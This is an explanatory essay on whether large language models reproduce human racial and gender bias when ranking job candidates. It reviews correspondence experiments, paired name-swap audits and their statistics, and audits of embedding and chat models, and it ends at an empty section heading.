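# Do Large Language Models Reproduce Human Gender and Racial Bias When They Rank Candidates?

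## What human evaluators do and how a language model is tested against them

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous body of human writing, that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Products such as ChatGPT run on these models. Employers now use them to read résumés, summarise interviews and rank job applicants, and some investors use them to sift startup pitches. People used to do this work, and decades of experiments show that, on average, they treat otherwise equal applicants differently by race. The question is whether the models also treat equal applicants differently by race or gender.

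The popular answer, "bias in, bias out", is that a system trained on data produced by people who discriminated against a group will discriminate against that group too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* applies this idea to language models, which it says can absorb and repeat human biases from the vast amounts of online text they are trained on.

Whether a system inherits human bias depends on what it learns to predict. If a firm trains software on its past hiring decisions to pick out applicants like those it hired, any bias the managers had becomes part of the target. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes such bias as "baked into the algorithm itself". The same problem arises when the target is managers' ratings of their staff or customers' ratings of workers.

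If the firm trains the software on how well its employees later performed, the bias can flip, as Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Suppose a manager hires white applicants when he expects them to score at least 60 out of 100 on the job, but Black applicants only when he expects at least 70. His expectations depend partly on things the database doesn't record, such as how the interview went. Among employees with the same recorded information, the Black employees needed stronger unrecorded qualities to be hired, so they tend to perform better. The software therefore rates Black applicants higher than it would have if the manager had been fair.

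Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It requires that performance data exist only for people who were hired, that the manager holds one group to a higher standard for reasons other than expected performance, and that he sees something missing from the data. It also requires an unbiased measure of performance, which is hard to obtain. If the data scientist records every rejected applicant as a failure, the software inherits the manager's bias, as it ordinarily would.

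A general-purpose language model fits neither account well, because it learned from all kinds of text and then from feedback on its answers, and wasn't trained specifically to predict hiring decisions or job performance. Researchers therefore can't predict the direction of its bias from theory and have to measure it against what people do.

### The human baseline

The standard way to measure hiring bias is a correspondence experiment, in which researchers send real employers fictitious applications under different names and count the replies each name gets. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known example. In 2001 and 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent most employers four résumés,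 two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a distinctively Black name to one résumé in each pair.

Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for résumés with Black names, so the rate for white names was about 50 percent higher. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white name increased callbacks as much as about eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

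The modern benchmark is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest companies in the United States. They aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one white name in each pair. They spread each company's jobs over different counties so that a single prejudiced branch manager could not determine the result. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names.

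| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Reply rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Reply rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Gap relative to the Black rate | 50% | 9% |

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) misquotes the 2022 gap as 1.6 points, when the original figure is 2.1. The error probably comes from a separate analysis in the original that lets the effect of race vary with other traits. In that analysis, 1.6 is the gap for one reference type of applicant, a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, clubs or pronouns. A model with a gap of about two points would match the human average, but would look worse than people if compared with the misquoted figure.

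The bottom two rows of the table also show how a gap can change little in percentage points but a lot in percent. The gaps in the two experiments differ by only about one percentage point, yet the proportional gap fell from 50 percent to 9 percent, largely because employers in the later experiment replied to many more people. A language model may accept a much larger or smaller share of candidates than either set of employers replied to, so any comparison with the human figures needs to include the overall rate as well as the gap.

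An average also conceals a good deal. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, while most companies showed only a mild gap. For gender the average gap was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out an average of more than about 0.6 points either way. But individual companies did favour one sex: clothing stores tended to prefer women, and some wholesalers men. This complicates the prediction of "bias in, bias out". On race, it says that a model should favour white names. On gender, a model that favoured men across the board would not be copying the average large American employer at all, though it might be copying some particular employers, or attitudes in the wider culture. (Investors' treatment of startup founders is a separate matter with its own evidence.)

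Both experiments measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. The 2022 applications also went through companies' online portals, where software may have done some of the sorting, so the results may not reflect human judgment alone. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with which outside vendor's system ran the portal, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between companies.

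### How a language model comes to rank people

Training has two main stages. In the first, called pretraining, developers use a very large body of text to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. The text has no labels marking which sentences are true, fair or kind. The model learns whatever regularities improve its predictions, including which names tend to appear near which jobs. The result, a base model, continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

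The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. They also discourage insults, slurs and open discrimination. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) note that post-training removes much of the openly discriminatory output of base models, but warn that it can introduce biases that are difficult to foresee. A finished model therefore reflects human judgement from both its original training text and these later corrections, and the two may conflict.

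An employer can get a ranking from a language model by asking it to score each candidate, to give a yes or no on each, or to choose between or rank several candidates. For scores, Gaebler and colleagues gave models a job description, a résumé and an interview transcript, and asked for a short written summary of the candidate, then for ratings from 1 to 5, ending with an overall recommendation from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should go on to a phone screen. Rozado (2025), in *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, used the simplest kind of choice, which he also described in City Journal. He gave models two résumés, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked them to select the more qualified person. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, an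 experiment with startup pitches, examined the scores that identical pitches received under different founders' names, and which pitches came first and last.

The same preference can produce very different results depending on the test format. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model values two otherwise identical candidates at 7.1 and 7.0 out of 10. If it has to give whole-number scores, it gives both a 7. If it has to decide whether to call each candidate back, with a threshold around 5, it approves both. But if it has to choose one, it picks the candidate valued at 7.1 every time. A win rate of 60 or 70 percent in forced choices therefore cannot be compared directly with a callback gap of two percentage points. Forced choices can also show a position effect, in which a model favours a candidate because of where that candidate appears in the prompt.

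The yes-or-no format can also hide bias. If a model answers yes for 99 percent of applicants, hardly any pairs of candidates can receive different answers, so the gap will be tiny however biased the model is.

Software can also rank candidates without asking a model for a verdict, by using an embedding model. This is a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The software can embed a job description and a thousand résumés, then sort the résumés by how close their lists are to the job description's. A name is part of the text, so it changes the numbers slightly. Those numbers can carry information about race and gender, which Gaebler and colleagues used to choose the names for their experiment. They embedded 100,000 names sampled from North Carolina's voter file and trained a simple statistical model to predict race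 and gender from the numbers. They then selected the twenty names that the model rated most predictive of each group.

### The paired test

To test whether a name changes a model's answer, researchers use a stricter version of the correspondence experiment, called a paired test. They give the model the same application twice, changing only a signal of race or gender.

Researchers start with applications that are either real or built to look real. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Gao and colleagues generated four pairs of profiles to suit each of about 6,000 real job postings.

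Next the researcher removes anything that could contradict the new identity. In the Texas applications, this included the applicant's name, titles such as "Ms.", pronouns, references to a husband or wife, and the applicant's college, since a women's college or a historically Black one would signal gender or race. The researcher then inserts a name that strongly suggests one group, chosen from a list of such names, and adds matching pronouns. The rest of the application, including education and work history, stays the same.

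A careful researcher also checks that the model can identify the race and gender each application is meant to convey. Otherwise, a finding of no gap could mean that the model did not recognize the name as Black or female. Gaebler and colleagues showed the altered applications to the models and asked for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answer matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the exceptions came from weaker models that refused to answer or returned nonsense.

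Finally, the researcher gives the model the two versions in separate conversations with identical instructions and compares the answers. A model in a new conversation has no record of the last one, so it can evaluate the same résumé under both names, which makes the test cleaner than any possible with people. An employer would notice the duplicate, so the human experiments had to use different résumés and let random assignment even out the differences over thousands of applications. Kline and colleagues even waited a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. With a model, each application can serve as its own comparison, and if the answer changes consistently with the name, the researcher can attribute the change to the name.

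Researchers in these experiments can assign names but not race, and a name signals more than race, so it is hard to say what the name stands for.

The most serious worry is that employers might react to the social class a name suggests rather than to race. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's birth records, about 92 percent of the white girls with one of the experiment's names had a mother who had finished high school, against 61 percent of the Black girls. If class explained the result, then within each race, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks. The correlation was slightly negative in all four groups, which counts against this explanation, though none of the correlations was statistically significant.

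But that answer relies on who actually has the names, while employers act on what they assume about those people. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked more than 11,000 people about 1,000 full names. On average, people assumed that someone with a typically Black name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a typically white name. When one of the surveys stated the person's degree, the class gap persisted, although it was much smaller if the degree came from an Ivy League university. Listing a degree on a résumé therefore weakens the class signal but doesn't remove it. A language model trained on what people write could easily have learned the same association.

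Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, collected impressions of 228 first names and found that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white. The Black names in the 2004 experiment seemed significantly younger than the white names, even though the researchers had picked both from births in the same years. Stating each applicant's age helps with this problem, and Kline and colleagues gave every applicant a date of birth.

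Names also differ in how common they are and whom they represent. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers might dislike any unfamiliar name, and found no systematic tendency for more common names to get more callbacks. Rarity poses a slightly different problem for a language model, which has less information about names that are rare in its training text. Distinctively Black names are also unrepresentative, because most Black parents in the United States do not choose them, as Gaddis (2017) points out. Names such as Jalen and Nia are more common among children of highly educated Black mothers, and survey respondents were less likely to read them as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. The names that signal race most clearly thus tend to signal a less privileged background too.

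*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) reports a more general version of this problem. Its ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics vary widely, even among names of the same race and gender. The practical defence is to use many names so that the quirks of any one average out, but this does not correct for a trait, such as perceived class, that differs between the two lists as a whole.

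The test is still useful despite these confounds. An employer or a model that passes over Lakisha for Emily on identical records has treated two equal applicants unequally, whether the reason was race, class or an impression of youth. The confounds matter when explaining the gap or claiming that it applies to Black applicants with names like Robert.

A model can pass a name-swap test and still be biased. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. It would pass the test, but it could still mark people down through a proxy, a feature correlated with race or gender, such as wording or a career break. They found that models could often infer an applicant's race and gender from materials with the obvious clues removed.

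### The callback gap and McNemar's statistic

For yes-or-no answers, the basic measure is the callback gap, which is the percentage of white-named applications that get a yes minus the percentage of Black-named applications that do. For gender, it is the percentage for men minus the percentage for women. A positive gap means that white or male candidates get a yes more often, and a negative gap means the reverse.

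In a paired test, the gap between the two yes rates depends only on discordant pairs, in which the two versions of an application get different answers. In most pairs both versions get the same answer, which adds equally to the two rates. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named version got a yes, and *c* is the number in which only the Black-named version did, the gap across *N* pairs is 100 × (*b* − *c*)/*N* percentage points.

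Some discordant pairs would turn up even if race made no difference, because any change of wording can tip a borderline case. What matters is whether they fall more to one side than chance allows. If race had no effect, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. Over *b* + *c* tosses the difference between heads and tails averages zero and has a variance of *b* + *c*, so squaring the difference and dividing by *b* + *c* shows how surprising it is. This is McNemar's test, and the version that Gao and colleagues use is

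(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The 1 is a small correction for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth reference curve. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 percent of the time by chance alone, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In an invented audit of 1,000 pairs, the model gives both versions the same answer in 900 pairs. Only the white-named version gets a yes in 60, and only the Black-named version in 40. The gap is 2 points, about what Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The statistic is 19² / 100, or 3.6, just short of the threshold. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the split is 600 to 400 and the gap is still 2 points, but the statistic rises to 199² / 1,000, or 39.6. The odds of getting that by luck are below one in a billion.

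Both audits test the same model. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 pairs might have reported "no significant bias", which a careless reader would have taken to mean "no bias". With one pair in ten discordant, a test of 1,000 pairs has only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. About 2,000 pairs raise the chance to four in five. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed, so detecting a gap of half a point equally well takes more than 30,000. A small audit that finds no significant bias is therefore weak evidence against a gap of the size that human employers show.

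Very large audits have the opposite weakness. Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs for race. If 2 percent of those pairs were discordant, a gap of just under 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant, even though it is less than a tenth of the human gap. The size of the gap and its margin of error are therefore more informative than whether it is significant.

Adding pairs also helps only if they provide independent evidence. Gao and colleagues set their models to give the most likely answer every time, so new information has to come from new names, résumés and jobs, not from running the same pair again. Their four pairs for each posting share a job, and a quirk in how a model responds to that job can affect all four. To allow for this, they recomputed the gap 2,000 times, each time drawing whole postings at random with replacement, and took the margin of error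 from the spread of the results. They also tested fourteen models, and fourteen independent tests at the 5 percent level have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so the threshold for each model is about 0.36 percent.

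## The view that models pass on the bias in their training data

The view that language models inherit human bias is a chain of four claims, and each one needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Human judgments are skewed. Experiments have to show that people treat equal applicants differently.
2. The skew leaves traces in text. Researchers have to find that people write differently about different groups.
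3. Training absorbs the traces. The best evidence comes from changing the text, retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.
4. The model's rankings express what it absorbed. Paired tests have to find a gap, and the gap has to run in the same direction as the human one.

If one of these links failed, a model could still be biased, but not because it had copied people. The callback experiments strongly support the first link for race. The support is weaker for gender, because large American employers showed almost no average gap in callbacks between men and women.

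### When the training data are ratings

The chain is shortest when a system learns directly from evaluators' scores, because the traces are then the judgments themselves. Suppose a rater scores applicants out of 100 according to

*r* = *q* − δ*g* + *e*

Here *r* is the rating and *q* is the applicant's quality. The term *g* is 1 for members of a group that the rater marks down and 0 for everyone else, δ (delta) is the size of the penalty, and *e* is random noise that averages zero.

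A system that minimises its squared errors will predict the average rating of applicants who look the same in its data. If the data record both quality and group, the noise averages out and the prediction is *q* − δ*g*. If the penalty δ is 10 points, the system marks every member of the group down by 10 points. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but doesn't remove the penalty.

The obvious remedy is to delete the group column. The system then predicts *q* − δ*p*, where *p* is the probability that an applicant belongs to the group, given the rest of the file. If nothing in the rest of the file is related to group, *p* is the same for every applicant, so every score falls by the same amount and the ranking is fair.

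But suppose half the applicants belong to the group, and a phrase unrelated to quality appears on 80 percent of members' résumés and 20 percent of everyone else's. Applicants whose résumés have the phrase lose 8 points, whether or not they belong to the group, and those without it lose 2. Members lose 6.8 points on average and other applicants lose 3.2, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain.

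Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, tested a version of this view. They generated 24,000 artificial résumés, scored them on merits such as education and experience, and then lowered the women's scores. They trained a small neural network on most of the résumés and looked at its top 100 from the remaining 4,800. When the network was given each candidate's gender, its top 100 had 87 men and 13 women. Without gender or any proxy for it, the split was even. When the researchers withheld gender but added data from a photograph of the candidate's face, the top 100 had 77 men and 23 women, even though the photo software had been trained to recognise individuals, not to tell men from women.

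Written text can also serve as a proxy for gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) ran short biographies of the same artificial candidates through nine embedding models. They could predict gender from the original biographies at least 97 percent of the time, and about 75 to 80 percent of the time after they removed names, pronouns and titles.

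They then trained scoring systems on the penalised ratings and checked how many of the 100 best candidates, judged by the fair scores, made the systems' top 100. With the original biographies, the systems selected at least 90 percent of the qualified men but only 35 to 47 percent of the qualified women. Editing the biographies made the ranking much fairer but still left a gap, with the systems selecting 78 to 86 percent of the men and 61 to 71 percent of the women.

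The simple model applies the same penalty to every member of the group, which may not be accurate. Rambachan and Roth show that if an evaluator is biased mainly against members whose records resemble those of the other group, a system without access to group membership may put more of the penalty on the other group. So hiding the group column usually makes the outcome less severe, but also harder to predict.

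Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known case of a system that learned from a company's own hiring records. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

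By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to those terms but could not rule out that they would use other proxies for gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

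The case is better evidence about proxies than about the source of the bias. Dastin does not report what outcome the programs were predicting. If it was past hiring decisions, that outcome could have reflected managers' prejudices. But a system that favoured résumés resembling the ones Amazon already had would also have favoured men, because most applicants were men, even if every manager had been fair. The tool also often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations, so it is unclear whether any woman missed out on a job because of it.

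### When the training data are ordinary text

A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text about people rather than from evaluators' verdicts on them, so pretraining gives it no δ to estimate. Any human bias it picks up at this stage must come from associations between words.

These associations can be of two kinds, which should affect rankings differently. A model that associates women with nursing and men with engineering should favour women for some jobs and men for others, whereas a model that associates one group's names with pleasant words should favour that group for every job.

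*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a study of nearly a million recent job advertisements by Damelang, Rückel and Stops, which found that the language of job listings still divides along gender lines. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts a well-known test by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan that used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear around it. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and women's names were more closely tied to family, relative to careers, than men's names were.

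*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the names test with a different list of emotional words. In the text, both Black and European American names were more closely associated with positive words than with negative ones, but the association was stronger for European American names.

The second link holds in that text treats groups differently, but those differences need not match the differences in how employers treat them. An accurate report that most nurses are women strengthens the association between women and nursing, though nobody has discriminated in writing it. A manager who throws out applications from Black candidates may never write about it. People also write a great deal condemning discrimination.

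Correlation isn't enough to establish the third link, so some researchers have changed the training text and observed the effect. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of openly documented models, reran the last 7 percent of training with the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. Any difference in gender bias between the original and retrained models must then come from the change in pronouns.

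Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a narrower change, swapping pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations they were testing. They measured bias by testing whether a model is better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job. The swap reduced the bias, which is good evidence that training text is one of its causes. But it didn't remove the bias, and they say that the pairing of pronouns with occupations is not the only cause. Neither experiment involved race or the ranking of applicants.

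Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tried to connect associations to decisions, the fourth link. They tested eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. First they gave each model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels next to each word. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Those labels are also colours with connotations of their own, and the bias was weaker, but still present, when the researchers used African names instead.

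They then asked the model to make decisions. In one task, it wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across the tasks, the word-association scores predicted the biased decisions better than older embedding-based measures did. This result was important because GPT-4 had shown little or no bias on three standard benchmarks.

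But Bai and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out bias, by forcing a choice between two people and keeping the choice from looking offensive. The candidates in the hiring task also had no fixed qualifications to compare. The task shows that models can assign jobs by stereotype when nothing else distinguishes the candidates, but not that stereotypes change how models rank real résumés for a single job.

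### Wilson and Caliskan's résumé experiment

For that last step, people most often cite Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public datasets, covering nine occupations from chief executive to secondary school teacher. At the top of each résumé they put one of 80 first names, 20 for each combination of race and gender. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

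Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models to measure how close each résumé was to each job in its occupation. Their later summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), reports nearly 40,000 pairings per model. With 80 names each, that makes over three million comparisons. They also checked that résumés without names were closer to jobs in their own occupation than to other jobs. This shows that the method can distinguish between occupations, but not that it can identify the better candidates within one.

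They then treated the closest tenth of the résumés for each job as the shortlist, and tested whether each group appeared on it equally often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. In numbers of tests, the results were:

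| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White or Black names | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Men's or women's names | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men or Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women or Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women or Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women or white men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

The printed 8.6 percent must be an error, because each test is 3.7 percent of the total and 8.6 is not a multiple of 3.7. Wilson and Caliskan identify two occupations in which Black names did better, both with the same model, so the true figure is probably two tests, or 7.4 percent.

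These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. They do not mean that 85 percent of the people on the shortlists were white, or that a white applicant has an 85 percent chance of beating a Black one. A test counts as a win for white names if the difference is statistically significant, whether they get 52 percent of the places or 90 percent. A split of about 58 to 42 is enough when there are 160 places to fill, and 51 to 49 is enough when there are 10,000. The Brookings summary gets this wrong when it says that Black men's résumés were "selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women's. The 14.8 percent is the share of tests, 4 out of 27, in which Black men's names did better.

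The 27 tests are also not independent pieces of evidence. They use the same names, so if a model tends to score one name low, that can affect the results for every occupation. All three embedding models are adaptations of Mistral-7B, and one of them is a further adaptation of another. It is safer to treat the study as a detailed examination of one family of models.

The result for gender looks less reliable than the headline finding implies. Men's names did better overall, but women's names did much better than men's among Black names and slightly better among white names. These results can all be correct because the comparisons draw their shortlists from different pools. But a model that consistently favors men should favor them within each race. The disadvantage of Black men relative to white men is far more consistent.

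Even that result depends on the choice of names. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 5.5 to one, so Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used white names that were as common as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in 6.

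This is a problem for the inheritance view, because the models may have been favouring familiar names rather than white ones. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022), an earlier study, had the same problem. It found that racial bias in word embeddings correlated with racial hostility, but that the relative frequency of Black names in the text explained all of the correlations.

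An applicant is still at a disadvantage if a model ranks her lower because her name is rare, and the original list is closer to the mix of names an employer would see. The second list is a fairer test of the narrower question of whether the models learned a bias against Black people, but it is imperfect. To find white names that were rare enough, the researchers had to include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest older applicants. The original list also has problems, since it includes names such as May, Hope and Grant, whose counts presumably include many sentences where those words aren't used as names.

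A name has more influence when a résumé contains less other information, but the influence did not always favour the groups that the full résumés had favoured. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and a job title, the number of tests with a significant gender difference rose from 17 to 23, and all of the increase came from tests that favoured women. White names did better in 17 of the race tests and Black names in 9.

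Wilson and Caliskan also compared the models' preferences with the makeup of the workforce. If the models had only learned who does which job, they should have favoured women most in the occupations where women are most common. One model favoured women's names for engineering jobs, where women make up 15 percent of the workforce, the lowest share of the nine occupations. No model favoured women's names in human resources, where women make up 77 percent. Black names did better in two occupations, one of which was secondary school teaching, where only 6 percent of workers are Black.

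Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat white and male as the default for every job, instead of learning a separate stereotype for each one. The inheritance view could then still hold, with models inheriting a general preference instead of facts about the workforce. But a general preference for white people should have persisted when the names were equally common, and a general preference for men should have appeared within each race. The exceptions are also few, and software assigned the résumés to occupations, so the results for any one occupation are uncertain. The results are evidence against the models simply copying the workforce, but they don't establish what the models did instead.

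Finally, Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which, unlike chatbots, don't give verdicts on applicants that developers could correct. Post-training may change the effect of what a chatbot learned earlier, which is why *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) examine how bias changes during training. Wilson and Caliskan's results are a reason to worry about software that sorts résumés by similarity, but they can't be carried over to a chatbot acting as a hiring manager. When Gao and colleagues tested chat models in that role, only the old GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male candidates.

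## The view that newer models have reversed the human pattern

The main evidence for this view is Gao and colleagues' audit of fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. They used real postings for entry-level jobs at large American companies, chosen to match the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. For each posting, the model was given the company, job title, location and date, then a candidate's education and work history, and it answered yes or no.

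The gender test compared a man and a woman once with Black names and once with white names, so it used 48,048 pairs per model, twice the 24,024 in the race test.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured white candidates. Only the white-named version got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named version did in 443. The gap of 2.12 points is nearly identical to the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The model also favoured men by 1.92 points. Only the man got a yes in 1,750 pairs, and only the woman did in 827.

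No later model significantly favoured white candidates or men. In the table, a negative gap means the model favoured Black or female candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap that stays significant after the Bonferroni correction. The yes rates come from the race test.

| Model | Release | Yes rate | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
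| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
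| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

After the correction, seven of the thirteen later models favour Black names and six show no clear gap. Nine of the twelve later models with gender results favour women. GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap by race or gender.

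"Reversal" describes the race results better than the gender results. Kline and colleagues found almost no average gender gap among large American employers, so a model that favours women differs from those employers without reversing their behaviour.

### Did the bias change over time?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed an inherited bias and then, as developers got better at it, brought the models closer to neutral. They infer this from release dates, but their sample includes only one model from 2023. Other researchers who tested models from that year mostly did not find a preference for white men.

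Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from job offers to loans and visas. When the prompt stated a person's race and gender, the model was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than for white men. It was less likely to answer yes for people over 60. When only a name conveyed race and gender, the preferences were much smaller, and the one for Black people was not statistically significant. These results are good evidence against a general preference for white men in 2023, but weak evidence that Black names helped.

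Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude Instant, on the Texas teaching applications. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applicants from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants got at least a 4 more often. These estimates were imprecise, and the groups might have differed in their qualifications, so the researchers then changed the names.

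When the researchers changed the candidates' names, the models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though the differences were smaller for the two Mistral models. To test whether the models were tailoring their ratings to the racially diverse Texas district, the researchers replaced it with a mostly white district in West Virginia, but GPT-3.5 showed much the same pattern. The pattern also held when they supplied only the résumé, and when they told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination.

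The preference for women was already clear in 2024, when *JobFair* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) tested ten models on 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. The study made three versions of each résumé, labelled male, female or with no gender, and ranked them by score. All ten models ranked the female version higher on average, and for seven of them the difference was statistically significant in at least one industry. A November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was among the most biased against men, with a significant gap in all three industries.

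So the model favours men in one audit and women in others. Wang and colleagues also list earlier studies of GPT-3.5. One found that it favoured male and white names, another that it was biased against men, and a third that it had no detectable bias. The versions tested may differ, since OpenAI updated the model during 2023.

The test format may also explain why the results differ, though this has not been established. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of candidates, so the results mostly show which of the weakest candidates it rejects. Ratings compare candidates over the whole range. If a model prefers men among weak candidates and women among strong ones, both results would be correct.

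Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which would fit a single cause such as post-training. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but slightly below zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest preference for women but no significant race gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest preference for Black names but only a modest one for women.

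The suggested return to neutrality fits OpenAI's models, whose race gap goes from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the panel, has the second-largest preference for Black names.

Post-training could still be the cause. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also propose this as a hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the Texas study. Testing it properly means comparing the same model before and after post-training, which neither audit did. The audits do support the claim that many chat models have favoured women since at least 2023, and that several have favoured Black candidates too. They don't establish that models as a whole reversed their bias in 2024.

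### Small models, thin profiles and one-word answers

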